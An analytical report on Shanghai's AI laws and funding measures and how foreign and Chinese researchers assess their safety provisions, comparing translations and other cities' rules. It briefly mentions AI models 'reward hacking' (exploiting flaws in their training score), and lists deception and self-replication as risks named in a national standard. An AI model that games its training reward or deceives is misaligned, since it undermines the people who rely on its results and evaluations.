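# How outside researchers read Shanghai's AI policy and its safety provisions

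## What has Shanghai adopted, and who outside its government studies it?

Shanghai is one of China's main centres for artificial intelligence. Its 394 larger AI companies produced more than 637 billion yuan of output in 2025, according to CGAIG's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026), an article from the state magazine *Outlook Weekly* that a research centre at the city's Fudan University republished. Since 2022 the city's legislature, several of its departments and its Communist Party committee have all issued texts on how to develop and govern the industry. Researchers in the United States and China have translated some of these texts and assessed others. Much of their interest is in whether Shanghai's programmes address severe risks from the most capable AI models or mainly promote an industry.

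Shanghai has the rank of a province and answers directly to the central government. Its People's Congress can pass regulations that are binding within the city if they do not conflict with national law, and its departments can fund industry on a province's scale. However, the rules that bind developers of generative AI come from the central government. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described the arrangement in a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. National regulations covered recommendation systems in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Under these rules, providers file their systems with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and some or all must also pass a security assessment. Tse then listed softer layers of governance: technical standards,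 ethics reviews, certification and, last, the policies of provinces and cities.

The Shanghai Party committee's cyberspace office publishes a local tally of registered generative AI services, which reached 157 in April 2026. The tally measures compliance with national rules, so it is not evidence of a separate Shanghai safety regime. Kwan Yee Ng, Tse's colleague, said in the same interview that regulators were not using the national registry to address the gravest risks, though they could adapt it to do so.

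A city's policies are worth studying even if the binding rules come from elsewhere, because Chinese authorities often try out a policy in one place before extending it to the whole country. For that reason, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, think that safety provisions in local policies could foreshadow national ones. However, some local experiments may never be extended.

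### The texts in date order

Shanghai has issued guidance on AI since 2017, but its first AI rules with the force of law came in 2022. On 22 September that year, the standing committee of the Shanghai People's Congress adopted a regulation on promoting the AI industry, which took effect on 1 October. Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) described it as China's first provincial-level regulation in the field. Shenzhen, a city below provincial rank, had adopted its own three weeks earlier. The 2022 Regulation is meant to promote the industry, but it also contains duties and prohibitions. It puts the municipal department of economy and informatization, which is responsible for industrial development, in charge of overseeing the sector.

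On 7 November 2023, that department again took the lead in issuing a policy, this time with four other city bodies. The policy was a set of measures on large models, the usual Chinese policy term for large general-purpose AI models. The American law firm Akin summarised them in *Measures in Shanghai to Promote the Innovative Development of Large-Scale AI Models* (2023). The measures are funding and promotion policy, with rewards for developers and support for the computing, data and testing they need. Officials can also build such policy on the law. In December 2024, the municipal government's general office issued a plan for spreading AI through the city's economy, *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024), and listed implementing the 2022 Regulation as one of its purposes.

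The subsidy measures of July 2025 are also funding policy. Fan explains in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* that companies were moving from pilot projects to large-scale use, and their operating costs had become a visible constraint. The city responded with vouchers that cover part of what a company pays for computing power, model use and data.

In July 2026 the city's market regulator, its economy and informatization commission and its science and technology commission issued guidelines for an AI standards system covering 2026 to 2028. By 2028 Shanghai is to lead or join work on at least three international standards, ten national ones and twenty for particular industries, according to the financial outlet Yicai in *《上海市人工智能标准体系建设指南 （2026—2028年）》印发* (2026). The guidelines are an administrative plan and create no duties for companies by themselves,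 and most technical standards start out as voluntary. But Tse pointed out in the Carnegie Council interview that Chinese regulators often cite standards in their rules, and that over time the standards can become requirements in practice. Standards on any subject count toward the targets, so Shanghai could meet them all without addressing severe risks.

On 24 July 2026, two days after Yicai's report, the Shanghai Party committee adopted its Opinions on making the city a hub for AI development and governance innovation. It approved two other documents at the same plenum, one on basic research and one on running a very large city. Yicai printed the plenum's resolution in full as *十二届上海市委九次全会决议* (2026). In it the committee instructs city officials to divide up the tasks and carry them out.

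A Party committee's opinions are not law that a company can break, but they carry force through the Party's authority over officials. In *坚持党的领导 统筹推进人工智能高质量发展和精细化治理* (2026), an essay on Party leadership over AI, Ding Botao of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences writes that a city-level leading group for the AI industry coordinates the work, holds departments and districts responsible for their parts and supervises the results. The editors of the city's propaganda bulletin had asked Ding and several other scholars to explain the plenum. The essay is useful for understanding how the Party intends the system to work, but it is poor evidence of whether the system works that way.

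In August 2026 Shanghai published several five-year plans that give AI a prominent place, including one that lists it among the new industrial clusters to be built up to a trillion yuan, as People's Daily Online reported in *布局未来！上海连发多份AI相关“十五五”规划* (2026). A new round of five-year plans was due in 2026 anyway, so the timing is at most suggestive and alone does not show that the Opinions shaped them.

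Whether a safety provision is an obligation depends on the type of document it appears in. A company can violate the 2022 Regulation, while the 2023 and 2025 measures only set conditions for receiving money. The 2026 Opinions are addressed to officials, who would have to turn them into rules or budgets before they affected developers.

### Frontier AI safety and the word *anquan*

Zhou, Ng and Tse take their definition of the risks from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. They use "frontier AI" to mean both highly capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. Frontier AI safety means preventing these systems from causing severe harm, for example through help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or through a loss of human control. The frontier moves as the technology improves. Their 2024 chart put GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 inside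 it and GPT-3 just below it, but much stronger models have since replaced all three.

This definition of frontier safety excludes lethal autonomous weapons and the protection of AI systems themselves, such as guarding a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) against theft. Ng told the Carnegie Council that unemployment caused by AI, though important, was also outside the definition. A city could therefore do a good deal about data protection, retraining and network security without addressing frontier safety in this sense.

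The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which makes it hard for outside readers to tell which one a policy means. Zhou, Ng and Tse use "AI safety" for harm that a system may cause through accident or misuse, and "AI security" for attacks on the system. They write "AI safety/security" where the Chinese could mean either.

The word "safety" appears in one English translation of Article 4 of the 2022 Regulation but not in another. The article describes the kind of AI industry the city wants, and in the Chinese text, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), the description ends with 敏捷治理安全, the words for "agile" and "governance" followed by *anquan*. The translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), has "agile governance and security". The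 city's own English version, *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), has "flexible governance and safety and security".

Each of the three phrases before this one ends in a word that describes what precedes it, as in "innovation clusters that are active." On the same pattern, this one means something like "agile governance that is safe" or "agile governance that is secure." Neither reading mentions severe harm from advanced models. Because the presence of *anquan* is very little evidence of whether a Shanghai text deals with frontier safety, readers have to check which harms the text names and which actions it requires.

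The term *anquan* covers both content and frontier safety in, for example, a national standard on generative AI that a cybersecurity standards committee finished in February 2024. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that the standard mentions deception, self-replication and use in cyberattacks or in biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but attaches no concrete measures to any of them. Only these risks fall under frontier safety, and the standard's detailed tests concern content. For instance, developers must sample at least 4,000 items from their training data, and 96 per cent of the sample must comply.

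### The observers and their ties

CSET contributes mainly through translation. Its edition of Shenzhen's law, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), names the outside translation company and the in-house editor and links to an archived copy of the Chinese text, so readers can check the wording. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, also translates Chinese technology policy and runs forums in which several specialists comment on a new document.

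AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, makes the same material searchable. Its entry for Shanghai's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) reproduces CSET's wording, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The entry's summary is machine-generated and marked as not yet reviewed by an editor. The entry also lists 22 September 2022 as the date of proposal and 1 October as the date of enactment, but the legislature adopted the regulations on 22 September and they took effect on 1 October.

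The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank unconnected with the Carnegie Council's interview series, publishes analysis of Chinese AI policy, most of it about national policy. These American groups have no stake in Shanghai's success. However, their distance limits what they can learn, because a translated regulation can show what a legislature adopted but not whether any department acted on it.

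Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is much closer to its subject. It publishes a newsletter, reports on AI safety in China, and databases of policies and research papers. In their 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse state that no government or political group funds or controls it. They also disclose that it advises on policy in China and has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, though they say none of them is connected with the report. Concordia has since written a risk management framework for frontier AI with Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed laboratory that builds and evaluates models. It also holds forums at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts each year with national ministries.

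The city's leaders in turn listen to the laboratory. On 25 August 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, gave a lecture on AI development and governance at the Party committee's study session, as Yicai reported in *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地！市委中心组学习会开展专题学习* (2026).

Such ties give Concordia access that a translator in Washington lacks. Tse told the Carnegie Council that the organisation had consulted experts in China to make sure its report matched their understanding. This catches errors, but it may also soften judgements if the people consulted work at the institutions under review. Concordia also wants to make international cooperation on AI safety easier, and it argued publicly for inviting China to the 2023 summit. A sceptic can fairly wonder whether it reads weak safety clauses generously.

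The 2024 report is some evidence against that suspicion. It criticised Shanghai AI Lab by name for claiming to have reduced "reward hacking" (the tendency to exploit flaws in the score used for training) in one of its models without saying how it measured success. The report also noted that the laboratory had tested the model mainly for performance and not against safety benchmarks. But the report predates the joint framework, so it cannot show how freely Concordia would criticise a partner now.

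Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which republished the *Outlook Weekly* article, is only formally outside the city government. It was launched at the opening ceremony of WAIC in July 2025. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), its job is to build capacity, coordinate policy and help develop widely accepted global rules for AI. Its director is Fudan's president, Jin Li. The city's science and technology system quoted him among the local leaders welcoming Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference (上海科技, 2026).

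The centre's commentary on the 2026 Opinions comes from the political scientist Gao Qiqi, in Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026). Gao cites forecasts that artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and concludes that governance has become urgent, but still treats development as the precondition of governance. To show how the two support each other, Gao uses the example of the American company Anthropic, arguing that its research on governance and interpretability partly explains its lead over OpenAI. Gao recommends regulatory sandboxes and published governance indices, and finds no fault with the Opinions. The essay shows that a scholar close to the policy sees it as a way for the city to gain influence and technical strength through governance, but it does not test whether the policy would reduce severe risks.

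## What do the translations show about safety in the 2022 Regulation?

All 72 articles of the 2022 Regulation are available in two English translations, one from CSET and one from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress. Most articles promote computing, data, talent and the use of AI. Chapter 5, which covers Articles 64 to 70, contains most of the provisions on ethics and risk, and some of these impose real duties. But no article sets a penalty or names the severe harms at issue in frontier AI safety.

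Timing partly explains this. The legislature adopted the Regulation two months before ChatGPT was released. Article 71 takes its list of AI technologies, which includes machine learning, computer vision and virtual reality, from a 2017 national plan. The list has no separate category for large general-purpose models, so the Regulation treats a frontier model like any other AI product.

### Principles and departments

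The two translations render *anquan* differently in Article 4, which sets out the principles for the industry. CSET uses "security", which someone reading only that version would probably take to mean protecting the state, its networks and its supply chains. Article 64 would seem to confirm this, because it refers to China's doctrine of national security and mentions supply chains. The city's translation uses "safety and security", and someone who read only that could reasonably conclude that lawmakers had also made safe AI a goal. The difference in wording matters little in practice, because Article 4 doesn't assign anyone a task.

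Article 6 assigns tasks to several departments but gives none the job of preventing severe harm from advanced models. The economy and informatization department must promote the industry it oversees, which gives it a reason to be lenient with companies. The science and technology department supports research and must "promote AI technology governance" in CSET's version, or "improve governance of AI technologies" in the city's. Neither version specifies what this governance involves. The cyberspace department is responsible for online content and network security, and the market regulator for standards and product quality. Even the national security department appears only in a list of bodies that are to make policies promoting the industry.

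Under Article 7, the city must set up a committee of experts from universities, research institutes and companies to advise on strategy for the industry. Its members could raise safety issues, but the article does not require them to.

Article 9 has more potential. It encourages any AI activity that existing rules do not explicitly prohibit, and it requires the economy and informatization department to "explore" a negative list for AI research and applications. A negative list names what is prohibited and permits everything else. Because this list would cover research as well as applications, the city could use it to ban especially dangerous experiments. However, the department could meet the requirement to explore a list without ever publishing one.

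CSET's web page ends at Article 12, which calls for public guidance on ethics, *anquan* and social values. Readers must download a file to see the rest, which includes all of the Regulation's prohibitions. AGORA has CSET's full translation on a single page.

### Testing, risk tiers and prohibited acts

The later articles differ a good deal in how firmly they bind anyone.

| Article | Who acts | What the article provides | Force |
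|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Developers and outside testers | Test models; report results to the city if the public interest is involved | Voluntary |
| 37 | Companies and industry bodies | Help write technical standards, including on data security and privacy | Voluntary, with city support |
| 42 | Industry bodies | Write standards for testing the safety of robots | City departments must promote the work |
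| 49 | City departments and industry bodies | Evaluate how well AI applications work and look into their social impact | Duty on departments |
| 64 | City departments | Inspect and supervise the security of AI applications | Duty, under other laws |
| 65 | City government | Review high-risk products; require disclosure for the rest | Duty, but the city must first write the procedures |
| 66 | City government | Set up an expert committee on AI ethics | Duty |
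| 67 | Anyone developing or applying AI | Avoid six kinds of harmful or illegal conduct | Prohibition |
| 68 | Providers of biometric identification | Adopt technical safeguards and manage their algorithms | Duty, under city supervision |
| 69 | Employers | Avoid discrimination when using AI to hire, schedule or promote | Duty |
| 70 | Public services | Consider the needs of elderly, disabled and other users, and offer alternatives if necessary | Duty |

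Article 16 is the Regulation's closest provision to model evaluation. Tests for dangerous capabilities would fit under it, but it mainly concerns trade in algorithm models, and the only risks it mentions are transaction risks. The economy and informatization department is also to explore a filing system for models that have undergone testing, but a developer that did no testing would not breach the article.

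Article 65 matters most for safety because it introduces risk tiers. The city must keep a list of high-risk products and services and review whether they comply with the rules. Low- and medium-risk products need only be disclosed in advance, and the authorities control them afterwards. The article does not define "high-risk" and leaves the procedures to the municipal government, so a developer cannot tell from the Regulation whether its model needs a review. Under the same article, departments must also explore "sandbox" regulation, in which companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

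The translations differ in substance on the last part of Article 65, about minor violations. In CSET's version, departments can draw up "a list of non-administrative penalties", which suggests that offenders face another kind of penalty. In the city's version, the list is of minor offences that bring no administrative penalty. The city's reading is almost certainly right. Asia News Network's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (2022), a China Daily report from the week of adoption, and the legal site China Justice Observer's *Shanghai Promulgates China's First Local Regulations on AI Industry* (2022) both describe the lists this way. Offenders would instead face criticism, guidance or a meeting with officials. The city's version also requires departments to draw up the list "in accordance with the law", a limit missing from CSET's. The Regulation mentions penalties only in this provision,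 which waives them for minor offences.

The ethics committee in Article 66 looks stronger in summaries than in the text. China Justice Observer describes its job as marking out the boundary of AI applications. Under the article, the committee writes ethical guidelines, advises departments, educates the public and encourages companies to set up their own systems. It also assesses the potential risks of AI in areas such as life, health and public safety. Even if it finds severe risks, it has no power to stop a product or demand information from a developer.

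CSET's translation is also inconsistent here, saying that companies are to build "ethics and security" systems but that the public is to learn about "ethics and safety". The city's translators wrote "ethical safety" in both places, so the Chinese phrase is probably the same. Readers could mistake CSET's change of word for a distinction that the lawmakers do not seem to have made.

National rules have since strengthened ethics review. They make institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work and add expert review for high-risk cases, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A Shanghai developer's firmer ethics obligations therefore come from the central government, as do its obligations on generative AI.

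Article 67 comes closest to covering severe harm. It prohibits products and services that endanger national security, public security or the personal safety of users. A company that sold a model capable of guiding a biological attack would arguably be in breach. But the wording covers what a company provides to others, so it is hard to apply to a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. The remaining prohibitions cover privacy, discrimination, unfair treatment of consumers, illegal deepfakes, and any conduct that breaks other laws or offends public morals. The Regulation adds no penalties of its own, though an offender may still be punished under national law.

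### The comparison with Shenzhen

CSET's introductory notes give very different impressions of the Shanghai and Shenzhen laws. According to the Shanghai note, the city wants to marshal computing infrastructure, finance and talent for its AI industry and to use AI in city administration. CSET also begins its Shenzhen note with the promotion of AI, but adds that the law stresses ethical guidelines to keep AI from aiding discrimination or infringing privacy.

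The contrast is unfair to Shanghai in one respect, because Article 67 of its Regulation prohibits discrimination and violations of privacy too, in terms close to those of Shenzhen's Article 72. Shanghai also imposes specific duties on biometric providers and employers, which Shenzhen's law does not. Nothing in the two notes indicates that Shanghai had legislated on ethics.

Shenzhen nevertheless requires more of companies. Its ethics committee must assess and supervise how they follow ethical norms, whereas Shanghai's committee only encourages them to explore their own systems. Shenzhen's companies must include ethics and security in their professional codes and staff training. Those that develop or apply AI must also assess the possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order and individual rights. If an algorithm affects the public interest, its provider must explain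 it in plain terms, which Shanghai only encourages. CSET's notes are therefore right that Shenzhen's law puts more weight on ethics, but they overstate the difference.

Shenzhen's regulation also has a clause on punishment, which Shanghai's lacks. It says violators will be dealt with under the Civil Code and national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights. Since those laws also apply in Shanghai, the clause probably makes less difference to a company's legal position than it appears to. Like Shanghai, Shenzhen left its city government to work out the risk tiers. The Shenzhen legislature's official explanation, which CSET translated along with the law, lists security, privacy and fairness as the problems AI had raised, and neither city was legislating for frontier safety.

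AGORA's machine-generated summaries use different words for the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws. AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) refers to balancing AI development and "safety", where CSET's translation of the law has "security". The summary for Shanghai has "security". Someone who searched the summaries for "safety" would find Shenzhen's law and miss Shanghai's, though nothing in the laws themselves explains the difference.

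### Zhang's argument that the laws are signals

The Regulation sets out many duties but attaches no penalties. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese AI laws work largely by conveying information and helping people coordinate, rather than by punishment. She draws on the American scholar Richard McAdams, who held that laws also change behaviour in these ways. In China, on her account, an AI law signals to investors and officials that the leadership wants the industry to grow, and the signal is credible because several departments have had to agree on the text. The law also gives agencies, companies and universities a common programme to organise around, but it gives the public little protection.

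Zhang's main example is the 2023 national measures on generative AI. The final version exempted services not offered to the public and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced illegal content. She sees the same priorities in the Shanghai and Shenzhen laws, which introduced risk tiers without explaining how to classify a product. She suggests that the cities were waiting, to avoid holding back the industry or conflicting with a future national AI law. She writes that in practice such provisions often seem to be "superficial formalities", and she worries that lenient regulators will react too late to prevent accidents or even disasters.

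The text of the 2022 Regulation largely supports her account. The duties most relevant to advanced models are either voluntary, as in Article 16, or depend on further decisions, as in Articles 9 and 65. The coordination is also clear, since Articles 16, 42 and 49 all give work to industry bodies. Yan Rui, the legislature's director of legal affairs, said at the time that the law aimed to promote the industry and emphasised innovation and guidance, according to Asia News Network. Article 68 fits this reading less well, because its duties on biometric providers are specific and a named department must supervise them.

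Zhang also writes, mistakenly, that both cities require advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications. Only Shenzhen does; Shanghai uses a list with compliance reviews. Her criticism of Shanghai still applies because a compliance review checks a product against existing rules, while an assessment can cover dangers that no rule has anticipated, including many of the risks from frontier models.

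Her claim about practice is harder to accept because her passage on local laws relies on their wording. She does not examine whether Shanghai wrote its procedures, published its lists or appointed its ethics committee. If it did, the tiers could be more than a formality. Other scholars support the general pattern but do not settle this point. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, found that China's central government both restricts and supports AI, while local regulation is supportive. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, describe a collaborative approach at both levels, in contrast to the usual picture of top-down control.

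Weng Guanxing, a lawyer at the Shanghai firm Wintell & Co, told China Daily that research is a process of constantly making mistakes, and that tolerating minor errors in research and development is normal internationally. This is a reasonable defence of leniency towards experiments that go wrong. But Article 65 covers minor violations anywhere in the development of the industry, including in production and business, and a company that breaks a rule while selling a product is not doing research. For frontier safety, the undefined high-risk tier is probably a more serious weakness than this exemption, because a violation that risked severe harm could hardly count as minor.

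In a later article, *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, Zhang (2025) still describes China's approach as business-friendly, but also as centralized, and she counts local experimentation among the strengths of the American system. If she is right, a provision in Shanghai's law is weaker evidence of future national rules than the city's reputation as a testing ground suggests.

### What DigiChina has translated

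DigiChina has concentrated on national policy. One of its first major translations was the State Council's 2017 AI plan, from which Article 71 takes its list of technologies. DigiChina has also looked at city policy, but *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) is a study of Beijing and mentions Shanghai only as the site of a national AI pilot zone and of WAIC. Searches of DigiChina's archive turn up no translation of a Shanghai AI text, although one may exist.

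English readers therefore lack a second independent translation of the 2022 Regulation. AGORA's copy repeats CSET's mistake about penalties. The city's version corrects that mistake, but it comes from the government whose law is under study. Readers also lack the expert commentary that DigiChina often publishes with its translations. They have the legislature's official explanation for Shenzhen, but neither AGORA's copy nor the city's English text includes an equivalent for Shanghai. Such an explanation would be most useful for Article 65, where it might show which products the drafters considered high-risk.

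## What has Concordia AI found in Shanghai's large model policies?

Unlike the 2022 Regulation, the 2023 large model measures deal directly with large general-purpose models. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #5*, a November 2023 newsletter, that the measures focus mainly on development. It identified one provision relevant to frontier safety, a planned national-level centre for testing models, and thought this could be the precursor to a national institution. China has since built up national testing, but mostly through central bodies, and searches found no report that the Shanghai centre opened.

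### What the measures contain

The official text, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2023), is dated 20 October 2023 and took effect the same day. Concordia AI and Akin both date it 7 November, which is probably when the city published it. Most of the policy's eleven articles deal with computing power, chips, data, applications and investment.

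Shanghai promises that developers who rent computing power through its coordinated system can recover up to 10 per cent of the cost, depending on the size of the cluster and the quality of their results. Operators who install capacity in Shanghai by the end of 2024 and let the city schedule its use can earn a reward. The city also plans an alliance to share training data and a section for trading such data on the Shanghai Data Exchange, and none of this support depends on a safety test.

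Article 2, on the testing centre, is much vaguer. The city is to build a national-level centre for "testing, verification and collaborative innovation" that looks at four aspects of large models, which Concordia AI translates as capabilities, safety/security, ethics and compatibility. The article encourages developers to have their models tested there but does not require it. It sets no budget or opening date and puts no single department in charge.

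The Chinese word translated as "compatibility", 适配, also appears in Article 4, where it refers to making chips and software work together. The centre was therefore probably meant to check, among other things, whether models run well on particular hardware, rather than whether they are compatible with human values. The second aspect is *anquan*, and Article 2 names no harms that would show whether the word covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Akin's summary mentions the centre but not what it would test, so it omits *anquan* altogether.

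Concordia AI describes two preprints from the same month by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, which give some idea of what researchers in Shanghai then tested as safety. One scored 12 models on fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality, and the best scored only 63 per cent. The other tested 14 models on fairness, individual harm, legality, privacy and social ethics, and found that they did much better on open-ended safety questions than on multiple-choice ones. Neither set of categories names the severe harms of frontier safety. This is only indirect evidence about the centre's remit, which could have been wider. The second result matters for any testing body because a model's safety score may depend heavily on the question format.

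Concordia's summary leaves out two other relevant articles. Article 6 supports state-owned companies and public institutions in preferring large models that have been tested and evaluated. This could give developers a commercial reason to have their models tested, and it is the closest the measures come to an incentive for safety. However, the article does not specify who must do the testing or what it must cover, so a developer might qualify with a performance test alone.

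Article 10 covers online services that run on large models and can influence or mobilise the public. Officials are to help the providers of these services complete the security assessments and algorithm filings that existing rules require. These national checks are the only mandatory ones in the measures. Districts with clusters of AI companies are also invited to explore new forms of regulation, but the article doesn't describe any.

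### The comparison with Guangdong

A week after Shanghai issued its policy, Guangdong province issued one on innovation in AGI. Concordia AI found that it too was mainly about development, with similar provisions on computing, data and applications, but that it was longer and had several safety provisions that Shanghai's lacked. It called for tiered supervision of high-, medium- and low-risk applications and for early warning of risks and catastrophes from AGI. It also supported watermarking (marking AI-generated content so people can identify it) and provided for safety norms and research on ethics.

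The comparison is accurate for the two policies, but it understates the safety provisions in Shanghai's rules as a whole. The 2022 Regulation had already introduced risk tiers and an ethics committee, so the city had less need to repeat them in a funding policy a year later. The difference on early warning matters more. The closest provision in Shanghai's Regulation gives the ethics committee the task of assessing potential risks, which is much less specific than a reference to catastrophe. However, Chinese policy often uses "AGI" loosely, and Guangdong's call for early warning does not show that it set up a warning system.

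Beijing also later went further on safety than Shanghai had in its 2023 measures. In July 2024 it published an action plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan's one paragraph on safety called for standards for safety testing, tests of whether models conform to ethical norms, and a warning system based on risk assessments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Guangdong and Beijing both had strong reasons to promote their own AI companies, so an interest in growth does not by itself explain why Shanghai's measures contained so little on safety.

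### Seven safety-relevant measures

By May 2024 Concordia had enough local policies to compare systematically. *The State of AI Safety in China* checks provincial-level policies for seven kinds of measure: alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), early warning of risks or disasters, international cooperation, supervision before deployment, ethics, safety or security testing, and watermarking. Overall, it found that local policies mainly aimed to speed up development but also touched on some of these subjects.

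The table below applies the seven headings to the Chinese text of Shanghai's 2023 measures. Concordia's marks may differ, particularly where a provision only partly fits a heading.

| Kind of measure | Present in Shanghai's text? | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or security testing | Yes | A planned centre, with voluntary testing (Article 2) |
| International cooperation | Yes | Encouragement for exchanges on large models in the Lingang free trade area, with no mention of safety (Article 8) |
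| Ethics | In part | Ethics as one of the centre's subjects, but no ethics review (Article 2) |
| Supervision before deployment | In part | Help with assessments and filings under existing rules (Article 10) |
| Alignment | No | |
| Early warning of risks or disasters | No | |
| Watermarking | No | |

On this reading, Shanghai has at least something under four of the seven headings, but that count makes its provisions look stronger than they are. International cooperation counts even though Article 8 is about building up the industry, and testing counts even though no developer has to undergo it. Readers can learn from this kind of comparison that a government put certain words into a policy, but not whether anyone received a budget, had a duty to act or faced a penalty for not acting.

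Judging a city only by its own AI policy can make it look more negligent than it is. Shanghai's measures do not mention watermarking, but the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft national rules in September 2024 that would require both visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content. Shanghai companies would have to follow such rules regardless of the city's policy.

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from the autumn of 2024, Ng said that Concordia had identified six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on AGI or large models. These are probably the three main hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, plus three others that *The State of AI Safety in China*, on which Ng based the talk, had already named in May: Anhui, which had an AGI policy, and Zhejiang and Fujian, which had broader policies on AI development. The figure is therefore weak evidence that local governments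 were taking up safety during 2024.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, gives less attention to local governments. Concordia found that the most notable developments of 2024 were in guidance from national leaders and in voluntary standards. The review's discussion of Shanghai focuses on a new AI safety and governance laboratory, which it compares with other countries' AI safety institutes. It does not mention the testing centre, for which Concordia had suggested a similar role in 2023.

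Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July 2026, ten days before the Shanghai Party committee adopted its Opinions. The report therefore cannot assess the city's most recent major policy. Concordia's newsletters between then and the end of October do not mention the Opinions in their titles, though an issue could discuss them under another heading.

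### From local trial to national policy

Concordia AI argued that Shanghai's testing centre deserved attention because it "could be a precursor" to a national institution in China. China often tries out policies locally first, and Shanghai and Guangdong are its most important centres of frontier AI outside Beijing, so their policies are likely candidates for wider use. Concordia AI also pointed to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just created to test advanced models.

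The claim about Shanghai's importance is well supported. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the three economic regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong account for more than 80 per cent of China's AI innovation and development. Most of the country's main AI safety research groups were in Beijing or Shanghai.

On 19 November 2023 the Shanghai AI Industry Association held a forum on the safety and alignment of large models, under the guidance of a district official. About 30 companies, laboratories and universities attended. Concordia AI saw the forum as a reason to think Shanghai could become an important pilot area for testing. One forum is weak evidence for that, but it does show that local officials and industry were discussing the subject within weeks of the new policy.

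The claim about local trials is more doubtful when applied to AI. In 2024 Ng added the condition that the central government extends a local policy if it sees the trial as successful. A centre has to operate before anyone can judge it a success, so a clause announcing one is weak evidence of what will happen nationally. Ng also cited a senior official of the national legislature who had suggested that local trials and flexible use of existing rules were preferable to immediate national legislation. Concordia AI's review of 2024 describes what appear to be the same remarks but mentions only flexible use of existing rules and minor legislation. Both accounts support the view that a national AI law would be slow to arrive, but only Ng's gives local trials a role in preparing it.

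On security assessments, policy moved in the opposite direction, from the central government to Shanghai. The central government issued its measures on generative AI in July 2023, and Shanghai's policy of that autumn directed officials to help companies comply. The national draft on watermarking was meant to carry out existing national regulations, and it built on a standard from 2023. A reader could easily mistake it for a local idea that had spread upwards, because Guangdong had expressed support for watermarking in November 2023, ten months before the draft. Showing that a local trial had influenced national policy would require evidence that national officials had studied the trial or copied its methods.

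Shanghai described its centre as "national-level". A city cannot make an institution national on its own authority, so the phrase suggests that Shanghai hoped for recognition or support from the central government. The centre may have been more a bid to host a national institution than a local experiment. If so, its future would depend as much on rivalry between cities and ministries as on how well it tested models.

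### The centre and national testing since 2023

The measures were to run until the end of 2025. In January 2025 Shanghai AI Lab opened China's first centre for testing and verifying medical large models, according to Xinhua's *China sets up first medical large model application testing center in Shanghai* (2025). This centre was much narrower in scope than the one planned in 2023. It was meant to help bring AI into healthcare, and Xinhua's report gives no sign that it fulfilled the earlier plan.

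The city could also have given the work to an existing body. One speaker or guest at the November 2023 forum was already a deputy director of a new centre for testing the quality of generative AI. The safety and governance laboratory of July 2024, discussed in the next section, is a partnership between part of Shanghai AI Lab and the city's centre for testing and certifying information security. Either the testing centre for generative AI or the laboratory might have taken on some of what Article 2 describes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* surveys the Chinese bodies whose work most resembles that of the British and American safety institutes. It does not include the planned centre among its five leading examples, which are Shanghai AI Lab, a national think tank, a national standards committee and two institutions in Beijing.

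National testing has grown considerably in the meantime. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI systems had registered under the 2023 national measures, 238 of them that year. Concordia AI describes a demanding process in which developers test a model against a bank of questions and give regulators access to it before release. Both the provincial and the national cyberspace authorities must approve it. A Shanghai authority therefore helps check a Shanghai company's public chatbot before release, but the tests concern content, discrimination and other domestic priorities.

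A standard for evaluating large models followed in February 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) divides its metrics into those for understanding and those for generation. The standard overlaps with the performance testing planned for Shanghai and leaves dangerous capabilities to other documents.

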